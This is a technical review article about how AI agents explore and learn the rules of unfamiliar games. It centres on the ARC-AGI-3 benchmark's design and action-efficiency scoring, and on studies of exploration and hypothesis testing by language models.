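# Exploration, hypothesis testing and world-model induction in AI systems that must learn unfamiliar interactive environments

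## Learning an environment's rules and goal by acting in it

An interactive environment is a world, often a game, that gives an agent observations and changes in response to the agent's actions. To learn an unfamiliar one, the agent must find out by acting what its actions do, what the rules are and what counts as success, without a manual or teacher. People do this whenever they pick up a new game. It is hard for AI systems because most of their training uses material that people prepared in advance, with a stated question and a known measure of success.

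The problem has a long history in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. The problem's main test case today is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, released it in March 2026 and described its design in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

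### The loop of action and observation

ARC Prize's documentation includes a toy game to teach people how to build their own. The game shows a few coloured patches on a grid. Clicking a patch removes it, clicking anywhere else does nothing, and the level ends when no patches remain. A player who hasn't read the code sees the patches and knows only that clicking is possible. Level one has a single patch. If the player happens to click it, the level ends, but the player can't tell whether clicking any patch wins or whether the board has to be empty. Level two has four patches. The first click on a patch removes it and play continues, so clicking one patch isn't enough to win, and emptying the board becomes the better guess.

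Every game of this sort runs the same loop. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, a full description of the world at that moment (in the toy game, which patches exist and where). The agent receives an observation $o_t$, a picture of the state that may leave things out, and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a new observation and, now and then, a reward. Arjmandi (2026), in *Sensi*, writes ARC-AGI-3 as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information:

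$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \Omega, O \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states, which the agent never sees directly.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions.
- $T$ is the transition rule, which gives the next state: $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$.
- $R$ is the reward function: $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations.
- $O$ is the observation function, which turns a state into what the agent sees: $o_t = O(s_t)$.

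"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that an observation can omit part of the state. In the general form that Arjmandi uses, $T$ returns probabilities over next states. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so *Tycho* (2026) and *Memento 3* (2026) use a plain function, as above. *Memento 3* also defines the goal as a set $G$ of states that complete a level. Under this definition, the reward is 1 when the agent enters $G$ and 0 at every other step, so feedback is sparse.

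Textbook planning in a POMDP assumes that the agent knows $T$, $R$ and $O$ and is unsure only about the current state. In an unfamiliar game the agent lacks almost all of this. Arjmandi stresses that it must discover both the dynamics and the reward function. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, add the structure of the state and the meaning of the actions to the list of things withheld, so the agent does not even know what kinds of object the world contains. What it does have is a growing log of its own experience:

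$$\mathcal{D}_t = \{(o_i, a_i, r_i, o_{i+1}) : i < t\}$$

A theory that reproduces this whole log can still fail on the next level, which may introduce a new object or rule. Courtis and colleagues therefore set a harder aim than fitting the log. The agent should efficiently learn a model that keeps predicting well enough for the agent to reach a goal it does not yet know.

In a deterministic environment, a single wrong prediction rules out a candidate set of rules, so the agent doesn't need to repeat the trial and count frequencies. In the Bayesian terms of *Memento 3*, the record of observations eliminates the models it contradicts and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged.

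Hidden state complicates this, since two situations can look identical and still differ. In the last level of the game ls20, fog hides everything outside the player's surroundings, and *Tycho* gives the example of a view that scrolls across a larger world. The same key press on the same visible screen may then produce different results, even though nothing in the game is random. An agent that gets conflicting results has to decide whether it has a rule wrong or has missed something the rule depends on.

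### Examples given and examples sought

The earlier benchmarks in the series posed a different learning problem, in which the test taker infers a rule from examples. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019 alongside Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. One rule turns every input into its output, and the test taker must infer that rule and apply it to a new input. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but required longer chains of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1.

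In these tasks, the learner receives pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, looks for a function $f$ with $f(x_i) = y_i$ for every pair, and answers with $f(x_{n+1})$. The learner has all the data from the start and knows what form a correct answer takes, and a designer chose the examples to reveal the rule. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes what the tasks measured as "passive fluid intelligence", where fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned skills.

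In a game, nobody chooses examples for the agent. The log $\mathcal{D}_t$ contains only the consequences of what the agent tried, so an agent that never pushes against a wall will never learn whether the wall gives way. Each observation also requires an action, which can waste energy, undo progress or lose a life. The agent must also work out for itself what a correct answer would be, which no earlier ARC task required.

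### Language models and the software around them

Most agents in ARC-AGI-3 research are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and produces a continuation one token at a time. The model's reasoning trace is the text it generates while working through a problem, before it gives its answer. Providers often keep this text private. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account when producing its next output.

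A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed during play. Some systems update them on each new problem, which is called test-time training. The others learn a game by accumulating text: past frames, notes, reasoning, and sometimes files or program code that the model can reread.

How much of this text remains available to the model depends on the harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its history, gives it tools and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One full frame takes 4,096 characters even without separators, so about forty frames were enough to reach that limit. OpenAI kept the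 reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter representation so that work can continue within the context window.

ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions, which it defines in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for all providers, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves a model's hidden reasoning state between moves and compacts long histories. Scores therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

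### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Sometimes it receives several frames at once, which show an animation, such as an object sliding across the board. The games are turn-based because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

Each game uses some subset of seven actions. Five are simple keys. Four of these correspond loosely to up, down, left and right, and the fifth might rotate, attach or fire something, depending on the game. The other two are Undo and a click on a cell at given coordinates. At each turn the environment lists the available actions, but it does not explain their effects or show which cells respond to a click. A click can land on any of 4,096 cells, so a clicking game offers far more choices than the list suggests. A separate RESET command restarts the current level and counts as an action, according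 to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

Systems receive almost no instructions. The prompt for official tests begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest concerns the format of replies.

Players need some prior knowledge, which ARC Prize limits to core knowledge priors, the basic assumptions about objects, space, simple physics and agents that people have from early childhood. Players may assume that objects hold together, persist, collide and hide one another; that shapes have symmetries, rotations, insides and outsides; that objects may fall, keep moving or bounce; and that some objects pursue goals. The designers exclude letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players rely heavily on the permitted assumptions. For example, without the idea of a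 persistent object, a learner has no reason to see two frames that differ in a few dozen cells as one square that moved.

The remaining design rules concern how a game teaches and how it resists luck:

- Each game has at least six levels. The 25 public games have between six and ten each, and *Schema* (2026) puts their total at 183.
- The first level is a tutorial, easy enough to convey the basic interaction without words.
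- Each game has several mechanisms, a mechanism being one rule under which an action or event changes the state in a given way. Later levels become harder by combining mechanisms. A single mechanism on ever larger boards, as in the toy game with the patches, counts as bad design.
- Each game must differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. As a test, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. If so, the games were probably too similar.
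- Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Tutorial levels get some leeway: on the first level of ls20 the chance is 1 in 355.

The games fall into three sets. The public set has 25 deliberately easier games that anyone can play. The semi-private set has 55 hidden games, on which ARC Prize tests commercial models through the providers' interfaces. The fully private set has another 55 games for the ARC Prize competition. The hidden games use a broader range of mechanisms with little overlap with the public ones, so public and semi-private scores measure different things even when they are calculated with the same formula.

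The *ARC-AGI-3* paper names four abilities that the games should test. Exploration is getting information by interacting with the environment. Modeling is turning observations into a world model, a representation of the environment's objects and rules that predicts what actions will do. Goal-setting is identifying worthwhile future states without instructions. Planning and execution is finding a path to such a state and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

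### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize measures all four by the number of actions an agent needs the first time it plays a game. The count includes actions spent learning the rules but excludes reasoning, tool calls and anything else that leaves the environment unchanged, so an agent with a good world model can simulate thousands of moves without adding to the count.

The score is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). For each level, ARC Prize ranks the first-time human players who completed it by their number of actions and takes the upper median as the baseline $h$. With either four or five finishers, that is the player in third place. If the agent completes level $l$ in $a_l$ actions, its level score is

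$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. Squaring makes waste expensive: twice the human number of actions earns 25% of the credit, and ten times earns 1%.

ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about where the cap of 1.15 applies. The paper's formula caps the ratio and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.3225, but the paper's text puts the maximum at 115%. The current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. *VISTA* (2026), whose results come from the official scorer, gives the same order. The cap therefore applies after squaring, and an agent reaches it with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

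Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. For a game with $n$ levels of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term is a ceiling that depends only on how far the agent got. The second is the weighted average of the agent's level scores. RHAE for a set of games is the mean of $E$ over all games in the set, as a percentage.

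Suppose a game has five levels with human baselines of 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40 actions. An agent completes the first four in 10, 40, 25 and 60 actions and fails the last.

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | failed | 0 | 0 |
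| Total: 15 | | | | 4.42 |

The game score is 4.42/15, or about 29%. The ceiling for completing four of the five levels is 10/15, or about 67%, so it doesn't affect this score. An agent can thus finish most of a game and still score below a third. If it had also solved the last level in only 20 actions, the squared ratio would be 4, which the cap would reduce to 1.15, and the game score would rise to 67.8%. The order of operations in the paper's formula would instead give 73.6%, a large enough difference to matter.

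Two details affect score comparisons. In official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level, when completing the level would earn 4%. In April 2026, it changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says the old baseline had let one lucky run set the standard, and estimates that the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

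### Six abilities and how they depend on one another

ARC Prize's four headings leave some of the work implicit. "Modeling" covers both proposing rules and checking them, and nothing in the list mentions retaining what one has learned, although a game of six or more levels is unplayable without it. A finer division, with planning left as the use an agent makes of the results, has six parts:

- Exploration is choosing actions for the information they bring.
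- Hypothesis testing is picking an action whose outcome will differ depending on whether a suspected rule is true.
- World-model induction is building a predictive representation of objects and rules from one's own observations and actions.
- Goal inference is working out which states count as success from rare signals and from cues in the environment.
- Memory is keeping observations, rules and unfinished plans usable over a long run of actions.
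- Transfer is applying what one level or game taught to another.

Exploration, model induction, goal inference, planning, memory and transfer depend on one another. Exploration supplies the transitions from which an agent induces a world model. The model then shows where exploring is worthwhile, since two candidate rules that fit every result so far may predict different results for an untried action. A goal is a condition on objects, so an agent cannot infer "all the patches must go" while its model contains coloured cells and no patches. A plan toward a guessed goal also serves as a test. Courtis and colleagues point out that if the plan fails, it yields a counterexample in a part of the model that matters for winning. The agent has to keep all of this in memory, and transfer requires it in a general form, because a stored rule may help with the next level but a stored sequence of moves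 solves only one.

An error early in this chain can spoil everything after it, so a low score alone does not show which ability failed. Arjmandi built two versions of an agent for ARC-AGI-3. The first solved two levels of the game ls20 and learned 15 correct facts about it, including how the player moves, what uses up energy and how to win. The second worked through a list of learning goals in about 32 actions, far fewer than comparable systems needed, but solved no levels. Its component for comparing successive frames had misreported what changed. The later stages used those reports to build a coherent but false account of the game, and the component that graded the agent's understanding rated that account highly.

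When the benchmark came out in March 2026, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described frontier AI as lacking the ability to explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations, and reported its score as 0.26%. By September, ARC Prize had measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the semi-private set with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

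## Exploration of unfamiliar environments

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) defines exploration as making choices that may be worse in the short term in order to gain information. The alternative, exploitation, means using what one already knows to get the best result now.

"Exploration" covers three activities that look alike to an observer. Suppose a player stands in a room with a grey wall and a blue wall.

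- Random variation is pressing keys for no particular reason, in case something useful happens.
- Reaching new states is going somewhere the player has not been, such as the far corner of the room.
- Reducing uncertainty about rules is choosing an action because its result is unknown, such as walking into the blue wall after the grey one has blocked the way.

Reaching new states is different from learning an environment's rules. An agent that pushes a block around an empty floor of 10 by 10 cells can produce 100 different states but learn perhaps one rule. Walking into a blue wall may leave the screen unchanged, adding no new state, but it shows whether blue walls are solid. Most exploration methods in reinforcement learning are designed to reach new states, because a program can count states without understanding the game. An agent can instead rate actions by their expected information gain,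 which is how much they should reveal about the rules, but it then needs candidate rules to compare.

### Why random action fails

If a level requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, only one of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences wins. An agent that chooses uniformly at random therefore succeeds about once in a million attempts.

Memory can greatly reduce the number of actions an agent needs to explore. Suppose an agent must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and any wrong choice sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses by coin flip needs about 2.1 million actions on average, the same as the number of tosses needed to get 20 heads in a row. An agent that remembers which options it has tried at each point needs at most 230: 20 mistakes, 190 steps to walk back to where it made them, and 20 correct choices. This only works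 if the agent can recognise a place it has visited and if the same actions always lead there, as they do in a deterministic game with nothing hidden.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes automated checks that enforced the benchmark's limit on success through random play. These include runs of a million random steps that must not complete any level after the tutorial.

### Exploration bonuses and Go-Explore

In a game with sparse feedback, a reinforcement learning agent gets no reward until it has already found a winning sequence. A common remedy is to add a reward for exploring:

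$$r_t^{\text{total}} = r_t + \beta\, b_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the game's own reward, $b_t$ is the exploration bonus and $\beta$ is the bonus's weight. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate $b_t$.

Count-based exploration gives the agent a bonus that depends on the number of visits $N(s)$ to a state $s$, typically $b = 1/\sqrt{N(s)}$. The first visit gives a bonus of 1, the fourth 1/2 and the hundredth 1/10, so the agent gradually loses its incentive to return to familiar states. The method suits small worlds, but on a large screen almost every frame differs from every earlier one in some detail, so nearly all the counts stay at 1 and the bonus no longer distinguishes new places from familiar ones.

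Prediction-error methods replace the count with a learned measure of familiarity. A neural network predicts the agent's next observation, and the bonus is the size of its error. According to the literature review in Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, this bonus was enough for an agent to explore Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game.

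The weakness of this bonus is that it draws the agent to noise. An agent that finds a television showing random static may never leave, because its predictions never improve and the error stays high. The error for a real rule falls to zero once the network has learned it, but the error for a random event does not. For a fair coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss.

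Random network distillation, from 2018, changes what the network has to predict:

1. A network $f$ with random weights, which never trains, turns each observation into a list of numbers.
2. A second network $g$ trains to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has met.
3. The bonus is the remaining error, $b = \lVert g(o) - f(o) \rVert^2$. It is small for observations like those $g$ has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

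Because $f$ never changes, each observation has one correct answer, and $g$ does not have to predict random outcomes. A constant stream of new random noise can still attract the agent, because $g$ has not been trained on the new patterns.

ARC-AGI-3 games contain no randomness, but many have a status bar that shrinks with each move. A program that compares whole frames therefore counts each frame as a new state, even when the agent is walking in a circle.

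Go-Explore addresses a different problem, which is that an agent may reach a promising state, wander off and never find its way back, especially if it keeps trying random actions along the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached and how it reached them. It picks a promising state, returns there without exploring on the way, and then tries new actions. It adds new states and better routes to the archive and repeats the cycle. Rudakov and colleagues report that Go-Explore scored 25% above a human expert on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its rare rewards.

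Researchers developed these methods for games that an agent can replay for millions of steps. Rudakov and colleagues also doubt that curiosity suits ARC-AGI-3, since the most novel states in an unfamiliar game may have nothing to do with winning it.

### Search in the ARC-AGI-3 preview

Search did well in the first public contest on these games, which ARC Prize ran from July 18 to August 19, 2025. The contest had three public games for development and three hidden ones for the final test. The organisers ranked entrants by levels completed, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists the winners. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports the scores, which used an early version of the comparison with human action counts.

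| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Actions per completed level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learned which actions change the frame | 18 | 255,964 | 14,220 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph of states with a learned ranking | 13 | 109,108 | 8,393 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph of states | 12 | 278,158 | 23,180 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 2,378 | 8.04% |

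StochasticGoose, which Dries Smit built at Tufa Labs, used a small network with four convolutional layers to predict which actions would change the current frame. The agent favoured those actions and trained the network on the results. In the clicking game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which parts of the screen respond. Since a change in the frame doesn't mean progress, this method is still random variation, with the actions predicted to do nothing filtered out.

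Will Dick's agent Blind Squirrel kept a graph of the states it had seen and dropped actions that led in circles or had no effect. Whenever it completed a level, it worked backwards to label each state on that level with its distance from the finish. It then retrained a network on those labels to rank its next actions. It had no labels until it completed a level, so it had to find the first solution by searching.

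The third entry came from Rudakov, who later described it with Shock and Cowley. It involves no learning at all:

1. Divide the frame into connected patches of a single colour and treat each patch as one place to click. This replaces 4,096 possible clicks with a much shorter list.
2. Find anything that looks like a status bar and mask it, so that two frames that differ only in the step count become the same state.
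3. Sort the patches into five priority levels by size, shape and colour, with the likeliest buttons first.
4. In the current state, try an untested action of high enough priority. If none remains, take the shortest known route to a state that has one. If no such state is within reach, admit the next priority level.

With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, the complete method solved 19 levels across the six games, while random play solved nine. Without that limit, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in five eight-hour runs. The official run solved only 12 levels on the hidden games because a bug kept the program from recording which game-resetting actions it had already tested, so it could repeat the same action over and over. The corrected version solved a median of 16.

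Rudakov and colleagues also compared their method with Fluxonian, which used GPT-4.1 and solved five hidden levels, one fewer than random play. The comparison uses a single run of a 2025 model, and ARC Prize admitted that random search could beat some of the preview games. Rudakov and colleagues' method stalled on later levels of ft09 and ls20, where there were too many states to visit, and it would fail in any game with hidden state.

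### The cost of search when every action counts

The winners would score very poorly under RHAE, the current metric, because they used so many actions. People need fewer than five actions for the first level of vc33 and about 50 for the sixth. An agent that uses 350 clicks on the first level before it knows where to click can earn at most $(5/350)^2$, or 0.02% of the credit. ARC Prize's official tests would also stop it after fewer than 25 actions, because they limit agents to five times the human baseline. The podcast MLST, which Tufa Labs sponsors, describes StochasticGoose as a brute-force approach that collapsed once the organisers scored action efficiency and added unseen games.

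Search is still useful inside a world model, where moves don't count towards the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) concludes that the score favours careful analysis of the frame and planning by simulation over trial and error. However, the actions an agent takes to learn the model do count.

However, weak exploration can go unnoticed on the public games. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) sorts all 25 games by the strategy that works on them and concludes that none requires intelligent exploration. It also reports an RHAE of 0.529 for its exploring agent on five of these games, against zero for a version that doesn't explore. This comparison is not very informative, because the version without exploration couldn't plan until it had a hypothesis, so it never acted.

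### Language models in bandit tasks

A low score on a whole game doesn't show which ability failed, so researchers have tested language models' exploration separately, most often with the multi-armed bandit. In this task, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each of which gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. The agent sees only the result of the arm it chose.

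Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five arms. One arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. The researchers varied the wording of the prompt, how they presented the model's history, and whether the model could reason before answering.

In the most common failure, the model never chose the best arm again after some early rounds. Playing longer doesn't help, because the missing evidence can only come from the arm the model is ignoring. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in more than 60% of 500-round runs. In 100-round runs, it ignored the best arm for the entire second half 50% of the time, compared with 2% for Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average payout and shrinks the bonus as the arm gets more plays. In some other setups, the model avoided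 this failure by choosing all arms about equally often, so it never used what it had learned.

The only setup that produced adequate exploration was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and gave each arm's play count and average payout instead of a list of past rounds. With the raw list and everything else unchanged, GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of the run in 12% of 200-round runs, compared with 3% when it had the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that writing such a summary is easy for five arms but may itself be a hard problem in a complex environment.

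Later bandit studies had mixed results. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that letting models think raised their directed exploration, meaning choosing options because they are uncertain, to human levels when payouts stayed fixed. When payouts drifted over time, the models still fell short of people. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two arms with equal chances of reward. At settings that made answers nearly deterministic, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched arms after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Switching so rarely did not lower their expected reward because the arms were equally good, but the models had hardly tested whether they were.

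A language model may explore better if it doesn't have to invent its own strategy. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Arumugam and Griffiths in which a language model carried out the steps of a classical exploration algorithm. This could work substantially better than relying on a prompt alone to elicit exploration.

### Combination games and larger searches

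An unfamiliar environment, unlike a bandit problem, usually doesn't come with a full list of options. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used the game Little Alchemy 2, in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (1.3%) work. In 500 trials, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177 elements, people averaged 42, and GPT-4o found 35.

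Pan and colleagues explain the gap through two motives. One is uncertainty, which they measure with a bonus much like a visit count:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

where $T$ is the total number of trials and $t_e$ is how often the player has used element $e$. The other is empowerment, a preference for elements that open up many further combinations. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People balanced the two, while the models without extended reasoning relied mainly on uncertainty. The game flatters language models in one respect: anyone who knows what the words mean can guess that water and fire make steam. ARC-AGI-3 removes such clues.

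In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), 175 people and five models chose which of six potions to learn to brew. People gradually tried different potions, but most models either kept repeating one recipe or did poorly. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main test, and asking models to reason step by step helped only a little. Nobody told the players to learn all six recipes, so the result concerns what models choose to do on their own and may understate what they can do when asked.

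*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were explicitly instructed to find the highest reward they could within a fixed number of queries. One task hid a tall, narrow peak among many lower ones. A simple program, used for comparison, spent 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. With 36 queries, it reached 94% of the maximum and GPT-5 reached 85%. In another task, some branches of a tree offered good early rewards and then stopped improving. The simple program again reached 94%, but GPT-5 reached only 58%. Only three small models ran in reasoning mode, so these scores don't measure how well GPT-5 does when it reasons.

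JafariRaviz and colleagues then split the same number of queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. They had proved that this cannot beat an optimal single run in their tasks, but it helped the models because starting over freed them from their early commitments. Replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals also helped.

Models also stay close to earlier choices in scientific search. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to choose experiments from seven chemical and biological datasets. The reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet they picked candidates close to those already in the prompt. When the researchers removed the history, the models explored again. Akke and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to a lack of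 competence rather than a lack of intent to explore.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) found that models can retest earlier candidates too much or too little. In its simulated laboratory, each model had 160,000 candidate proteins and 60 noisy measurements, and could use each measurement on a new candidate or on one it had already tested. In the main setting, a simple scripted strategy used 24% of its measurements on repeats, compared with 44% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 75% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% on repeats and often relied on a single lucky reading. All five models ended up with a worse candidate than the script did.

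Repeating some measurements makes sense when readings are noisy, so these percentages don't apply directly to deterministic games. But when Karim and Keon made every reading exact, the three heaviest repeaters still used between half and nearly all of their measurements to repeat earlier ones.

Summaries had helped GPT-4 succeed in the bandit task, but here a running summary of the readings changed the rate of repetition by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repetition in all three models. The results probably differ because a bandit player sees all five arms but can lose track of the evidence, while a model facing 160,000 strings of letters must think of the next one to try. Karim and Keon conclude that the heavy repeaters ran out of ideas. An ARC-AGI-3 game can cause either difficulty, since an agent may have to remember the effects of a few keys or choose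 among thousands of cells to click.

### Which language models explore too little

The broadest test of free exploration found large differences between models. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi et al., 2026) placed agents in text-based worlds with household objects, science experiments and crafting. The agents had no task except to learn as much as possible in 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the places, objects and possible interactions on the researchers' checklist, GPT-4.1 discovered 49.3%, and three small open models discovered between 22% and 31%.

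Each explorer then wrote notes for the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which had to complete tasks in those worlds. Opus's notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. Notes from the smaller explorers lowered it, so a short or repetitive exploration can be worse than none.

Training can contribute to poor exploration. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards only for completing tasks, its coverage in free exploration fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. Adding practice runs that rewarded coverage gave it an average task success rate of 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. The rate reached 79.5% when the model could explore before attempting the tasks.

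Only some language models, then, explore too little. GPT-4 did with an ordinary prompt, and small open models still do. So do several larger models from 2025 and 2026 when they search a huge space of options that they must name themselves. But o1 found four times as many elements as the average person in Little Alchemy 2. Opus 4.5 explored most of what there was to find in its text worlds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's main fault was checking too little.

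None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra, but its near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with the Provider Adapter is informative because RHAE counts every exploratory action against the agent. The model learned the hidden games and won them in about as few actions as the median successful human player. Its much lower score with the Standard harness suggests that some agents may seem to explore poorly because they lose information they have already found.

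## Hypothesis testing through action

A hypothesis about a game is a rule that rules out some observations. "Blue walls are solid" rules out the player ever moving into a blue wall, whereas no observation can count against "blue walls may matter somehow". A test is an action for which rival hypotheses predict different outcomes. If every hypothesis predicts the same outcome, the action may still be worth taking, for instance because it brings the player closer to winning, but it doesn't help decide between them.

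### Expected information gain

Suppose a player presses an unfamiliar key on open floor and nothing happens. The level contains red, blue and green blocks, and the player can think of four accounts of the key, all equally likely:

- It removes any block next to the player.
- It removes only red blocks.
- It removes only blue blocks.
- It does nothing on this level.

Entropy, written $H$, measures the player's uncertainty in bits. For $N$ equally likely hypotheses it is $\log_2 N$, so here it is 2 bits. The expected information gain of an action $a$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy that will remain once the player has seen the outcome $y$:

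$$G(a) = H[p(F)] - \sum_y p(y \mid a)\, H[p(F \mid a, y)]$$

Here $F$ stands for the unknown true hypothesis and $p(F)$ for the probabilities the player gives to the candidates.

| Where the player presses the key | Accounts that predict a removal | Accounts that predict no change | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to a red block | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Next to a green block | 1 | 3 | 0.81 bits |
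| On open floor again | 0 | 4 | 0 bits |

A test next to the red block always gains 1 bit, because either result leaves two accounts and so 1 bit of uncertainty. Next to the green block, there is a one in four chance that the block disappears, which would leave only one account and gain 2 bits. Otherwise three accounts remain, and the gain is only $2 - \log_2 3$, or 0.42 bits. The average gain is $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.42 \approx 0.81$ bits. A player who starts with the red block can always finish in two tests by using the blue block next, while starting with the green block takes 2.25 tests on average.

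In a deterministic game, each hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome, so the expected information gain is the entropy of the predicted outcomes. A test with two possible results can't yield more than 1 bit on average. If the four accounts predicted four different changes to the screen, one press would yield the full 2 bits.

The most informative action is not always the best one. Suppose the green block is beside the player and the red block is 11 steps away. Testing the green block yields 0.81 bits for one action, while testing the red block yields 1 bit for 12, and RHAE counts every step. A test may also do damage the player can't undo. If the red block was the only thing holding a door open, removing it could make the level impossible to win, and restarting takes an action plus all the moves needed to get back. The player also may not need to know what the key does, because some levels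 can be won without it.

The formula also covers only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose the key removes a block only when the player is facing it, and the player hasn't thought of that. Once the tests have eliminated all but one of the listed hypotheses, the formula gives every further action an expected gain of zero, even though the remaining hypothesis is wrong.

### Confirmation bias and positive tests

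In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied what people do when their first hypothesis is too narrow. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal, the experimenter said whether it fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", but people usually think first of something narrower, such as "increasing by 2". They then try sets that increase by 2, such as 6-8-10, and the answer is always "yes". Trying 2-4-7 would have shown them their mistake, because it fits the hidden rule but doesn't increase by 2.

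*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule at their first attempt and 21 found it eventually. The six had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their current hypothesis for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. Wason's result became a standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

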